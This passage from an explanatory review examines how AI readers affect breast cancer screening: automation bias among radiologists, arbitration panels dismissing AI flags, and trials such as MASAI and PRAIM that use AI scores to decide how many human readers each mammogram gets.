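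So a radiologist who searches the whole image and writes down the right answer may still abandon it after seeing the AI's output. A service can prevent much of this by letting the AI add findings but not remove them. The radiologist records an opinion, the software locks it, and any suspicious finding goes forward whatever the AI shows. In screening, a woman whom the radiologist wanted to recall then cannot be cleared just because the AI marked nothing.

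The drawback is that the AI's output can no longer help radiologists withdraw false alarms, which it did quite well in Taib's test. A service that cannot handle the extra recalls could let a second person withdraw the finding, as long as that person has also looked at the image before seeing the AI's output.

### Accountability, explanations and hidden answers

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found signs that radiologists were less careful when the AI's result went on the patient's record. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided who needed a follow-up CT. The researchers used a simulated AI and deliberately made it wrong about four patients with lung cancer and eight without.

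| | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | False alarms when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Keeping the AI's result on file led to more false alarms than deleting it. It also seemed to lead to more missed cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists don't want a record of themselves disagreeing with an AI. Similarly, two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Departments usually have to keep records, but they can store the radiologist's first opinion next to the AI's result. A later reviewer can then see who was right, and readers have a reason to stand by their own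 judgement.

The box reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, which is odd because the AI drew no box on the cancers it called normal. The researchers think that boxes on other images saved readers effort, leaving them more attention for the rest. Practice may also explain the drop, since the session with boxes always came last. The analysis covered five radiologists and four cancers the AI missed, or 20 readings per session, so the difference is only two or three readings.

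Heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI, worked better in the Milan study. With heatmaps, radiologists followed 17.8% of the wrong advice, down from 36.1%, when the AI came first, and 17.2%, down from 33.9%, when it came second. But the heatmap session also came last, and the researchers had altered the AI's recommendations. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, they would sometimes have contradicted the false advice. When a real AI misses a cancer, its heatmap is likely to miss it too.

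Another idea is to hide the AI's answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians making diagnoses. On cases that the AI got wrong, they were 63% accurate alone, 53% with the AI and 62% when the system withheld doubtful answers. But withholding answers also increased false negatives, perhaps because clinicians took a missing answer as a sign that the patient was well. A message such as "the AI could not assess this image" would not look like a negative result, but it needs testing too.

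Some developers now show how reliable the AI is on each image. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that one such system for mammograms had a sensitivity of 93%, and that 94.6% of the women it passed had no cancer. In the UK screening data, about 99% of the women the AI passed had no cancer, even though that AI missed nearly half the cancers over 39 months. The new system's test set must therefore have contained a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. Hall's two figures don't measure whether radiologists become better at spotting the AI's misses.

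Automation bias is another reason to repeat the audit after an update. The radiologist Paola Clauser warns in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) that readers who are used to an accurate AI might not notice if it gets worse.

### People who learn with AI

Most of these experiments lasted a few sessions. Over years, radiologists who train with the same AI might come to make the same mistakes, which would make a second human reader less useful even when the AI is switched off.

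In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 336 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. The trainees studied ten lung CTs in a workshop and then judged whether nodules on 30 others were cancerous. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI in the workshop, in the test, in both or in neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 test scans.

They then worked out how accurate groups of three trainees would be if they decided by majority vote. The last column is the gap between that accuracy and what the same three people would reach if their errors were independent.

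| AI available | One trainee | Majority of three | If errors were independent | Cost of shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| In the test only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| In both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Learning from the AI made trainees more accurate but slightly increased the loss from shared errors. Three AI-trained readers still beat three who had never used it. Having the AI on hand during the test more than halved the loss. When a trainee without AI got a scan wrong, on average 57% of the others in the group had also got it wrong. Among trainees who had AI only during the test, the figure was 31%. The AI apparently helped many trainees with the scans that nearly everyone found hard, and they did not all follow it when it was wrong.

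For second reading, the share of cancers found matters more than average accuracy. Trainees who had AI only in the test found 70.6% of the cancers, compared with 78.9% for those who never had it, but their overall accuracy was higher because they made fewer false alarms. Trainees who had AI in both training and the test found about 83%, so teaching people with the AI before they rely on it may prevent this loss.

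There was no sign of lost skill either. In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, some had AI for the first 15 test scans and then lost it. They were 87.7% accurate on the last 15, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI. He and colleagues contrast this with studies in which school students did worse at maths after losing access to a chatbot, and programmers who had used AI to learn a new tool understood it less well. They suggest the difference is whether people still have to work on the problem themselves. A trainee can compare an AI's estimate with the CT scan beside it, but someone who copies a finished answer learns little.

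These trainees were beginners in a short experiment with prizes for the best scores, so the results can't show what happens to a specialist after five years of reading with marks on the screen. The lung nodule meta-analysis cites a review that found AI can reduce doctors' opportunities to maintain their skills, and argues that reading before seeing the AI's marks helps preserve those skills. That is plausible, but the studies it pools measured accuracy and reading time, not skill over the years.

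A department can check whether its radiologists are losing skill by having them read a test set without AI before the software arrives and again each year. It needs two sets of similar difficulty. Half the radiologists start with each set and then swap, so that nobody sees the same images twice and lower scores on a harder set are not mistaken for a loss of skill. Ten radiologists reading 40 cancers each would give 400 readings a year, enough to reveal a fall in sensitivity of about ten percentage points. The sets should include cancers that the AI misses, because the department will depend on its radiologists to find them.

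## Settle disagreements without discarding what the AI found

When an AI reader flags a mammogram that the radiologist read as normal, the case usually goes to arbitration. The arbiters are mostly other radiologists, who have learned to look for much the same signs of cancer. The additional cancers that AI detects did not look suspicious to the first reader, so the arbiters are likely to dismiss many of them too.

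### 8,732 arbitrations at two London centres

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured how many cancers a programme loses this way. They took stored mammograms from 50,000 women, half from each of two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. After exclusions, mostly for implants or a non-standard set of images, 45,602 women remained. They used Google's AI, which Kelly and colleagues had tested without arbitration in a larger group.

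For each woman, the researchers paired the first reader's recorded opinion with the second reader's (the human pair) and with the AI's (the AI pair). One centre arbitrates only disagreements, and the other arbitrates every case that either reader flags. Under these rules, the human pairs needed 3,449 arbitrations and the AI pairs 5,283.

Twenty-two readers from the two centres, working in pairs, decided all 8,732 cases. They looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then at the first readers' notes and the AI's boxes. They could tell which flags came from the AI but did not know the original outcome.

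The counts below come from the published percentages. Before arbitration, a cancer counts as flagged if either reader in the pair flagged it.

| | Human pair, before | Human pair, after | AI pair, before | AI pair, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352 cancers found at this screen | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) |
| 136 interval cancers | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
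| 235 next-round cancers | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The AI pair flagged 73 more interval and next-round cancers than the human pair, but arbitration reduced the difference to 10. The arbiters dismissed three quarters of those the AI pair had flagged. They also dismissed 30 of the 51 that the human pair had flagged, so cancers of this kind are hard to defend at arbitration even when AI isn't involved in flagging them.

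Overall sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and the recall rates were 3.9% and 4.2%. The AI was therefore an adequate replacement for the second reader. It did not lead to noticeably earlier diagnoses, although its flags before arbitration suggested that it could.

The two arbitration rules led to almost the same losses. The AI pair's detection of next-round cancers fell from 34.8% to 8.0% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 33.3% to 8.1% at the centre that arbitrated every flag. The effect on workload differed much more, with arbitrations rising by 142% at the first centre and 22% at the second.

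Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary reads, or cut it by 46% after allowing for women whose images the AI could not process. Assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five reads, Warren and colleagues estimate that this saved 36% of reading time at one centre and 44% at the other. Under the same assumption, their published counts give a saving of about a third at both centres. That is still large, but a service should check that its arbitrators have time for the extra cases.

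Arbitration is also inconsistent. Given the same two human opinions, the arbiters dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the centres had caught. A different pair of arbiters would probably not have dismissed some of the cancers that the AI found.

### Were the arbiters wrong about 93 cancers?

The arbiters dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged: 13 found at the original screen, 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers. Many of these dismissals were reasonable, although two Google managers, Xi and Golden (2026), describe them as mistakes by the panels in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the women, so the locations the AI flagged can be checked.

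| The AI's boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer and nowhere else | 24 |
| On the cancer and somewhere else | 20 |
| On one cancer but not another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

In the last group, an arbiter who saw nothing wrong inside the box was right about that area. Recalling those women might have led to a diagnosis, but only if the extra tests happened to cover the right area. The problem also affects software other than Google's. *Missed and true interval cancers*, a tomosynthesis study, found that another AI had marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11.

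False boxes may also have made arbiters trust the AI less. The dismissed cancers had an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all cancers. An arbiter who has just rejected two boxes may dismiss the third too readily.

The 24 women with a single correct mark are the best argument for changing how arbiters work, though hindsight makes the AI look better even in these cases. The experts who marked the locations knew where a cancer had later appeared, so a correct AI mark doesn't prove that enough was visible at the time to justify a recall.

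The arbiters also saw far more false alarms than cancers. They correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women. Recalling every woman whose flag they dismissed would have meant about 25 false recalls for each cancer, or nearly 50 for each cancer that the AI had located at least in part. Among the women the arbiters did recall in the AI arm, there were four false recalls for each cancer.

### Earlier mammograms can justify a dismissal

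Arbiters had an earlier mammogram for three quarters of the 93 dismissed cancers, compared with half of all arbitrations involving the AI. They said the earlier images changed their decision in 65.7% of those cancers (71% in the paper's discussion) and in 60.0% of all AI-arm cases with earlier images. Arbiters therefore seem to rely heavily on earlier images whatever the outcome.

Dismissing an AI finding because it looks unchanged from earlier images is usually sensible. A spot that has looked the same for three years is probably harmless, and the AI can't take that history into account because it reads only the current images. The arbiters knew this, and 12 of the 21 who answered a survey said the AI was unreliable when earlier images existed. But a slow-growing cancer can also look stable, and arbiters who expect the AI to be wrong in these cases may be too quick to dismiss what it found.

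Warren and colleagues suggest designing the AI to use earlier images, which would remove the arbiters' main reason for discounting it. Until then, a service could ask arbiters to check the spot the AI marked against the same spot on the earlier mammogram. In the study, arbiters saw the earlier images before they knew which spot the AI had marked. Nobody has tested whether the order matters.

### How Stockholm's panels treated the AI's flags

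The London arbiters knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, but decisions in the ScreenTrustCAD trial did (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and Lunit's AI independently read mammograms from 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it while viewing the AI's score and outlines.

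Reading by the first radiologist and the AI led to 261 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. The radiologist and AI flagged 21% more women, but the panels dismissed enough of those flags that 4% fewer women were recalled.

A later paper by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, breaks down the panels' decisions by which readers, human or AI, had flagged the exam.

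| Flagged by | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The top two rows are comparable because in both, one reader flagged the case and two passed it. The panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by a radiologist as one flagged only by the AI, yet the women recalled after an AI flag were six times as likely to have cancer. In the 2023 paper, Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the panels more inclined to dismiss the AI's flags.

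That looks like a bias against the AI, but the table isn't enough to confirm it. Perhaps 86 of the AI's flags were striking and the other 1,800 were obviously harmless, in which case the panels chose well. To judge that, we would need to know how many of the 1,800 women had cancer, but the trial tested only women whom the panels recalled. The researchers planned a follow-up at 23 months, which could provide that number.

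The evidence that panels are too lenient with radiologists is stronger. Panels recalled 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged and found 18 cancers. The other 605 were false recalls, more than half of all those in the table. A panel that was somewhat stricter with these cases could recall more of the women whom only the AI had flagged without increasing the total number of false recalls.

### What each rule costs in false recalls

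The table compares several rules with ordinary double reading by two people and arbitration. All figures are per 10,000 women screened and come from the published counts or percentages.

| Rule | Where | Extra cancers | Extra false recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the second reader, panel decides | Stockholm | 2 | 15 fewer |
| AI replaces the second reader, panel decides | London | 2 | about 30 fewer |
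| AI is a third reader, panel decides | Stockholm | 3 | 12 |
| AI is a third reader, panel decides | Germany | 7 | 91 |
| A separate reviewer checks cases that only the AI flagged | Hungary | 7 | 23 |
| The same, with a stricter AI threshold (simulated) | Hungary | 6 | 9 |
| AI replaces the second reader, recall if either flags (calculated) | London | up to 28 | about 820 |

The Dutch study *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* implies a benchmark of six or seven extra false recalls for each extra cancer detected by adding a second human reader.

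**Recalling every woman flagged by either reader** discards nothing, but it would recall roughly one woman in eight. It would find at most 28 extra cancers, because the AI had often marked the wrong place and some tumours would not have shown up on further tests. With 30 false recalls for each extra cancer, few programmes could justify it unless the AI raised far fewer false alarms.

The German figures come from Lehnen and colleagues, whose consensus panels included the two original readers and a programme director. The panels recalled 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 4.6% in Stockholm, even though the original readers had not flagged these women themselves. The higher recall rate did not lead to many more cancer diagnoses, with about 1.2% of the AI-only flags leading to one in Germany and 1.0% in Stockholm.

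The software, thresholds and populations differed, so this comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that asking a panel to accept more of the AI's flags will mostly produce false recalls, unless the panel also gets better at recognising which flags are real.

Panels that settle disagreements between two people recall a larger share. In *Arbitration cancers*, Garnett (2011) reports that third readers at an English service recalled 27% of 5,635 such cases, and 8.4% of those women had cancer. In *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, Robinson and Johnston (2024) counted 312 recalls and 40 cancers among 815 cases at a service in Northern Ireland. These panels had easier decisions to make because only one reader had passed each mammogram.

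**A separate reviewer.** *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes adding the same kind of check as GEMINI's to ordinary double reading in Hungary. One of three very experienced radiologists reviewed each case that the AI had flagged but double reading had passed. Across 15,953 screens during live use, the reviewers examined 1,186 cases, recalled 48 women and found 11 cancers.

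This rule gives the AI's flags their own reviewer, who can learn over time what the software tends to get right. But the reviewer still knows that colleagues passed the case, and reviewers in the study recalled only 4% of the women the AI flagged. The study did not follow up the rest, and several of its authors worked for Kheiron, the company that made the AI.

None of these studies hid from the arbiter whether a person or the AI had flagged the case. Hiding this would be a direct way to remove any prejudice against the AI. The software would have to draw both readers' marks in the same style and leave out how many people had passed the case.

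If blind panels in Stockholm had recalled women flagged by the AI as often as those flagged by a single radiologist, they would have recalled about 33 more per 10,000 women. If they had become equally strict with both, recalls might not have increased. The number of extra cancers they would have found is unknown.

The closest evidence on blinding arbiters comes from Cooper and colleagues' study of English centres, which looked at blinding second readers instead. Recall after arbitration was 3.96% at centres where the second reader was blinded and 4.16% at the others. But first readers at the blinded centres also recalled fewer women, which blinding could not have caused, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

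### Treat the highest AI scores differently

Arbitration rules usually ignore how far an AI score is above the threshold. In Hungary, Ng and colleagues simulated a stricter threshold on the live cases, which cut reviews from 1,186 to 457 and false recalls from 37 to 14 while losing only one of the 11 extra cancers. A service with overwhelmed arbiters should probably try a stricter threshold first, since fewer false flags might also make arbiters take the remaining flags more seriously.

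Another approach is to challenge the radiologist only when the AI's score is very high. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme in which a "safety net" prompted radiologists to reconsider such cases. Radiologists saw the prompt for 2,233 of 260,739 examinations and accepted it for 1,077 (48%), which shows that they will change their minds when an AI rarely interrupts them. The accepted prompts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two false recalls per cancer. The other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway, so the prompts may have added fewer than 204.

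Warren and colleagues raise the possibility of recalling women with very high scores without arbitration. None of the trials above tested this, but *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* provides data for a rough estimate of the effect. The 1% of examinations with the highest scores included 63.5% of the cancers found at screening but only 8.1% of the interval cancers. For every 10,000 women screened, automatically recalling that group would mean recalling between one and two women with an interval cancer and about 61 with no cancer diagnosed before the next screen. Radiologists would already have recalled some of those 61, so the increase in false recalls would be smaller.

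Extending automatic recall to the next 1% of scores would pick up about one more interval cancer per 10,000 women, but it would also recall 91 women without cancer. Automatic recall therefore makes sense only for the very highest scores, and it would recover few of the cancers that arbiters now dismiss. Showing arbiters the score may not change their decisions. The London arbiters never saw it, but the Stockholm panels did and still dismissed 95% of the AI-only flags.

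### Offer another test instead of a yes or no

An arbiter who sees nothing in the area the AI marked can recall the woman on little evidence or leave her to wait up to three years for her next screening. A more sensitive test would be a third option, and it could find a cancer even if the AI had marked the wrong place.

The best evidence for this comes from ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial that Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. It included 1,315 women with negative mammograms whom an AI had rated as high-risk. The researchers counted a failure of early detection if a woman had an interval cancer, an invasive cancer over 15 mm or cancer in the lymph nodes. Over 27 months there were 4.8 failures per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 in the group without MRI, or one failure avoided for every 47 women offered a scan.

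The software estimated these women's risk, and no panel had to agree with an AI that a particular spot looked suspicious. But the women whose AI flags the London arbiters dismissed were also at high risk. About 33 per 1,000 went on to have an interval or next-round cancer within 39 months, so a trial of MRI in that group would be worthwhile.

Cost is the main obstacle. The dismissed group was about 5% of the women screened, and Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, notes that MRI takes too many resources to offer to everyone. Hall does not report how many false alarms the scans caused, so we can't compare this option with the others on false recalls.

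A cheaper version would invite these women back for another mammogram after a year. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up but did not test it. If the repeat mammogram had the usual London false-recall rate of about 3%, it would add roughly 16 false recalls per 10,000 women originally screened. The figure would probably be higher, since the AI has already found something odd in these women's images. Some fast-growing cancers would also appear before the year ended.

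### Follow up the flags that arbiters dismiss

For a service that already has two human readers and wants AI to catch what they miss, the Hungarian arrangement with a strict threshold is the best starting point. It keeps the human readers' detections and adds few false recalls. A service that needs AI to replace a reader can use a panel, but this is unlikely to bring many earlier diagnoses.

The service should keep a list of the cases that only the AI flagged and the arbiters dismissed, record the arbiters' reasons, and check the list against the cancer registry. A centre the size of either of the two London centres could expect to find 40 to 50 cancers on its list after 39 months. Radiologists can then compare the boxes the AI drew on the images with the places where the cancers appeared. If most of the boxes were in the wrong place, the service needs better software. If most were in the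 right place, the arbiters should see those cases, because they rarely learn which of the flags they dismissed were cancer.

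## Decide which examinations get fewer human readers

In sorting, the AI scores every mammogram before anyone reads it, whereas arbitration starts after two people have read it. The service then assigns two readers to examinations with high scores and one or none to those with low scores. Fewer than one screen in 100 leads to a cancer diagnosis, so sorting can save a lot of reading. The risk falls on women whose cancers get low scores, because they lose a reader who might have found the cancer.

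### What happens to a cancer with a low score

The risk depends on the threshold the service sets for using fewer human readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a German study in which the AI tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. That group contained 1.6% of the cancers that radiologists detected. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used Norwegian data to evaluate a model that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave 13% of screen-detected cancers a score below 10.

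The table applies these shares to 100,000 women among whom two human readers would find 600 cancers. It assumes that one reader finds 80% of the low-scoring cancers that two would find, and that about 90% of examinations score 9 or less.

| Per 100,000 screens | German "normal" tag (lowest 57%) | Scores 1 to 9 (lowest 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring cancers that two readers find | 9 | 77 |
| Lost if one person reads this group | 2 | 15 |
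| Lost if nobody reads this group | 9 | 77 |
| Readings saved with one reader, out of 200,000 | 57,000 | 90,000 |
| Readings saved with no reader, out of 200,000 | 114,000 | 180,000 |

On these figures, leaving the lowest-scoring 57% unread would save more work and miss fewer cancers than giving the lowest-scoring 90% a single reader. But a single reader also protects against software faults. If an update makes the software give low scores to obvious cancers, a person will still see them.

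The table leaves out any extra cancers that readers find with the AI's help and cancers that two readers would miss anyway. In the Norwegian data, only 45% of interval cancers had the top score. The other 55% would get one reader instead of two under a rule that gives scores 1 to 9 a single reader. A newer version of the model raised the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score, which readers were already finding, from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed the same.

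### MASAI's final result

The best evidence on sorting comes from MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the rules:

- **Scores 1 to 7:** one radiologist, who could see the score.
- **Scores 8 and 9:** one radiologist, who could also see the AI's marks.
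- **Score 10:** two radiologists, who could see the score and the marks.

Radiologists saw the marks last but could see the score from the start. Hernström and colleagues deliberately let them know how likely cancer was so that they would raise fewer false alarms when the score was low and overlook fewer cancers when it was high. Knowing the score could also lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer with a low score, through automation bias.

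Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10. Radiologists were told to recall women whose scores were in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers over two years, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

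| | Sorted by AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sorting examinations cut reading by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%, with almost no extra false recalls. The number of consensus meetings hardly changed (2,023 compared with 1,958), so the work did not shift to the panels.

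The rise in sensitivity should be interpreted more cautiously. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the comparison group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If most of the extra detections had been future interval cancers, the drop in interval cancers should have been much larger. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen or later, or would never have caused harm. Detecting any of these cancers raises sensitivity, but women benefit only if earlier treatment helps them.

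The types of cancer give mixed evidence. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and 33 of those were grade 1, the least aggressive grade. But the AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers found at screening, compared with 6 in the other group, and low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. The next screening round should help to settle this. If the AI led to earlier diagnoses, the women who had ordinary double reading should have more cancers found at their next screen than the AI group.

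### What non-inferiority leaves open

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. MASAI's margin was a 20% rise in the interval cancer rate. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its goal. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* leads with 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 70 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 28 more.

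The result also applies to the arrangement as a whole, so a benefit in one part could hide harm in another. For example, if single reading caused 10 extra interval cancers among women with low scores and the AI's marks prevented 21 among women with high scores, the trial would still show 11 fewer interval cancers overall.

The total also doesn't show how many cancers the AI and the radiologists both missed. The 82 interval cancers could include some that the AI scored low and a single radiologist missed, some that the AI marked and radiologists dismissed, and some that were not visible at screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is now reviewing which of the interval cancers were visible in retrospect. The team is also running the AI on the other group's mammograms so it can compare women with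 similar scores who had one reader or two.

Lobular cancer deserves particular attention in that review. Screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but it contrasts with the studies in which AI readers found lobular cancers that radiologists had missed. One possible reason is that some lobular cancers got low scores and so had no second reader.

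Other programmes may not get the same results. Sixteen radiologists did all the reading, on images from one make of machine, in Sweden, where only about 2% of women are recalled. Women there are also screened again after 18 months to two years. Women in the UK wait three years, so a cancer that sorting misses has longer to grow.

### PRAIM kept both readers

PRAIM was much larger, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 German screening sites, but two radiologists still read every mammogram. Those who chose to use the AI software saw a "normal" tag on examinations that the AI considered clearly unsuspicious. If they judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the "safety net" prompted them to reconsider.

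This warning appears only after the radiologist has decided, so it can't narrow the first search. But radiologists rejected about half of the warnings, and the researchers don't yet know how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

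The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose which software to use for each examination and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI than without it (44.5 compared with 38.4 per 1,000). The researchers adjusted for this by comparing examinations with the same tag and the same pair of readers, and a check with a made-up intervention found almost no false effect. That is reassuring, but a randomised trial would not have needed the adjustment.

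In PRAIM, radiologists also found cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. They found 20 in 154,891 tagged examinations (13 per 100,000) when at least one radiologist used the AI software, and 25 in 107,164 (23 per 100,000) when neither did. Automation bias could explain this difference, since the median reading took 16 seconds for a tagged examination and 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor a warning. But the counts are small, the choice of software could have affected them, and radiologists recalled about 1% of women with tagged examinations in both groups.

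The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recall would have fallen by 15%, and the number of readings would have fallen by more than half. These results appear to support removing both readers, but the calculation counts a cancer as missed only if radiologists had found it. Follow-up was too short to count interval cancers, so nobody knows how many women with tagged examinations had a cancer that the radiologists also missed.

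### Let the AI decide alone only when it is certain

Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested a rule that uses the AI's uncertainty to decide which mammograms radiologists read. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the study, which used 41,469 stored Dutch mammograms, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The AI gave each examination a probability of cancer and a measure of uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the AI's decision on whether to recall the woman was final. Two radiologists read all the other examinations.

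The AI decided 38% of examinations alone, which cut the radiologists' reading by the same share. Recall was 23.6 per 1,000 with this rule and 23.9 with ordinary double reading. Detection was 6.6 per 1,000 with the rule and 6.7 with double reading. The AI's area under the ROC curve was 0.96 when its predictions were certain and 0.87 when they were uncertain, so the certainty measure identified the examinations on which the AI was less reliable.

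The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious area. For a probability *p*, the usual formula is

entropy = −*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when the probability is 50% and approaches zero near 0% and 100%, so the rule only catches mistakes the AI makes with low confidence. If the AI gives a cancer a probability of 2%, the entropy is only 0.14, the rule classifies the decision as certain, and no radiologist sees the image.

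The test found one such mistake among the cancers that screening detected. A 52-year-old woman had calcifications that turned out to be cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI would have passed her with a confident prediction. The first radiologist also passed her, but the second found the images suspicious, and she was recalled after arbitration. The published rates imply that the AI made confident predictions for only about 77 women with cancer in the test half, too few to show how often such predictions are wrong.

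The rule would also have let the AI make 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom suggests that women may find the rule more acceptable if radiologists review those recalls too. That would add little reading, because recalls are rare.

### When shared difficulty helps

In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom says that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. Shared difficulty increases joint misses by a pair of readers, but it can be useful for sorting examinations because the AI's uncertainty then shows where people need help.

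In the earlier example, a radiologist misses 10% of easy cancers and 60% of hard ones. A second radiologist helps only by finding a cancer the first one missed, which happens for 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of easy cancers and 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of hard ones. Moving second readings from easy cases to hard ones therefore finds more cancers for the same work. The benefit shrinks for nearly invisible cancers. If each radiologist misses 95% of them, a second reading helps with only about 5%.

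Sorting does harm when the AI gives a cancer a confident low score. Suppose it does this to 20 cancers:

| The 20 cancers are | Missed with two readers | Missed with one | Missed with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for radiologists | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Hard for radiologists | 7 | 12 | 20 |

Removing both readers reduces the number of cancers detected by 20 if the cancers in the low-scoring group are easy for radiologists to spot, but by only 13 if they are hard. Removing radiologists therefore looks safer the more often they miss the same cancers as the AI. If the detection rate is stable, the low-scoring group may contain few cancers, or it may contain cancers that nobody was finding, and only follow-up can show which.

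### Sorting compared with an independent AI reader

The meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues allows a rough comparison of sorting with using the AI as an independent second reader. Each ratio in the table compares one arrangement with conventional reading, which was double reading in most of the studies.

| | Sorting | Independent AI reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07) | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.05) |
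| Women recalled | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.39) |
| Initial readings | 19% to 70% fewer | Mostly 50% fewer |
| Arbitrations | Unchanged to 29% fewer | From 21% fewer to 305% more |

The two approaches detect about the same number of cancers. Sorting seems to lead to fewer recalls, but the average for independent readers includes a study that recalled every woman flagged by either the AI or the radiologist, which raised recall by 90%. In ScreenTrustCAD, where a panel decided whom to recall, replacing a radiologist with the AI reduced recall slightly. Sorting's clearest advantage is that it creates no extra arbitration, the stage at which services miss many of the cancers that only the AI flagged.

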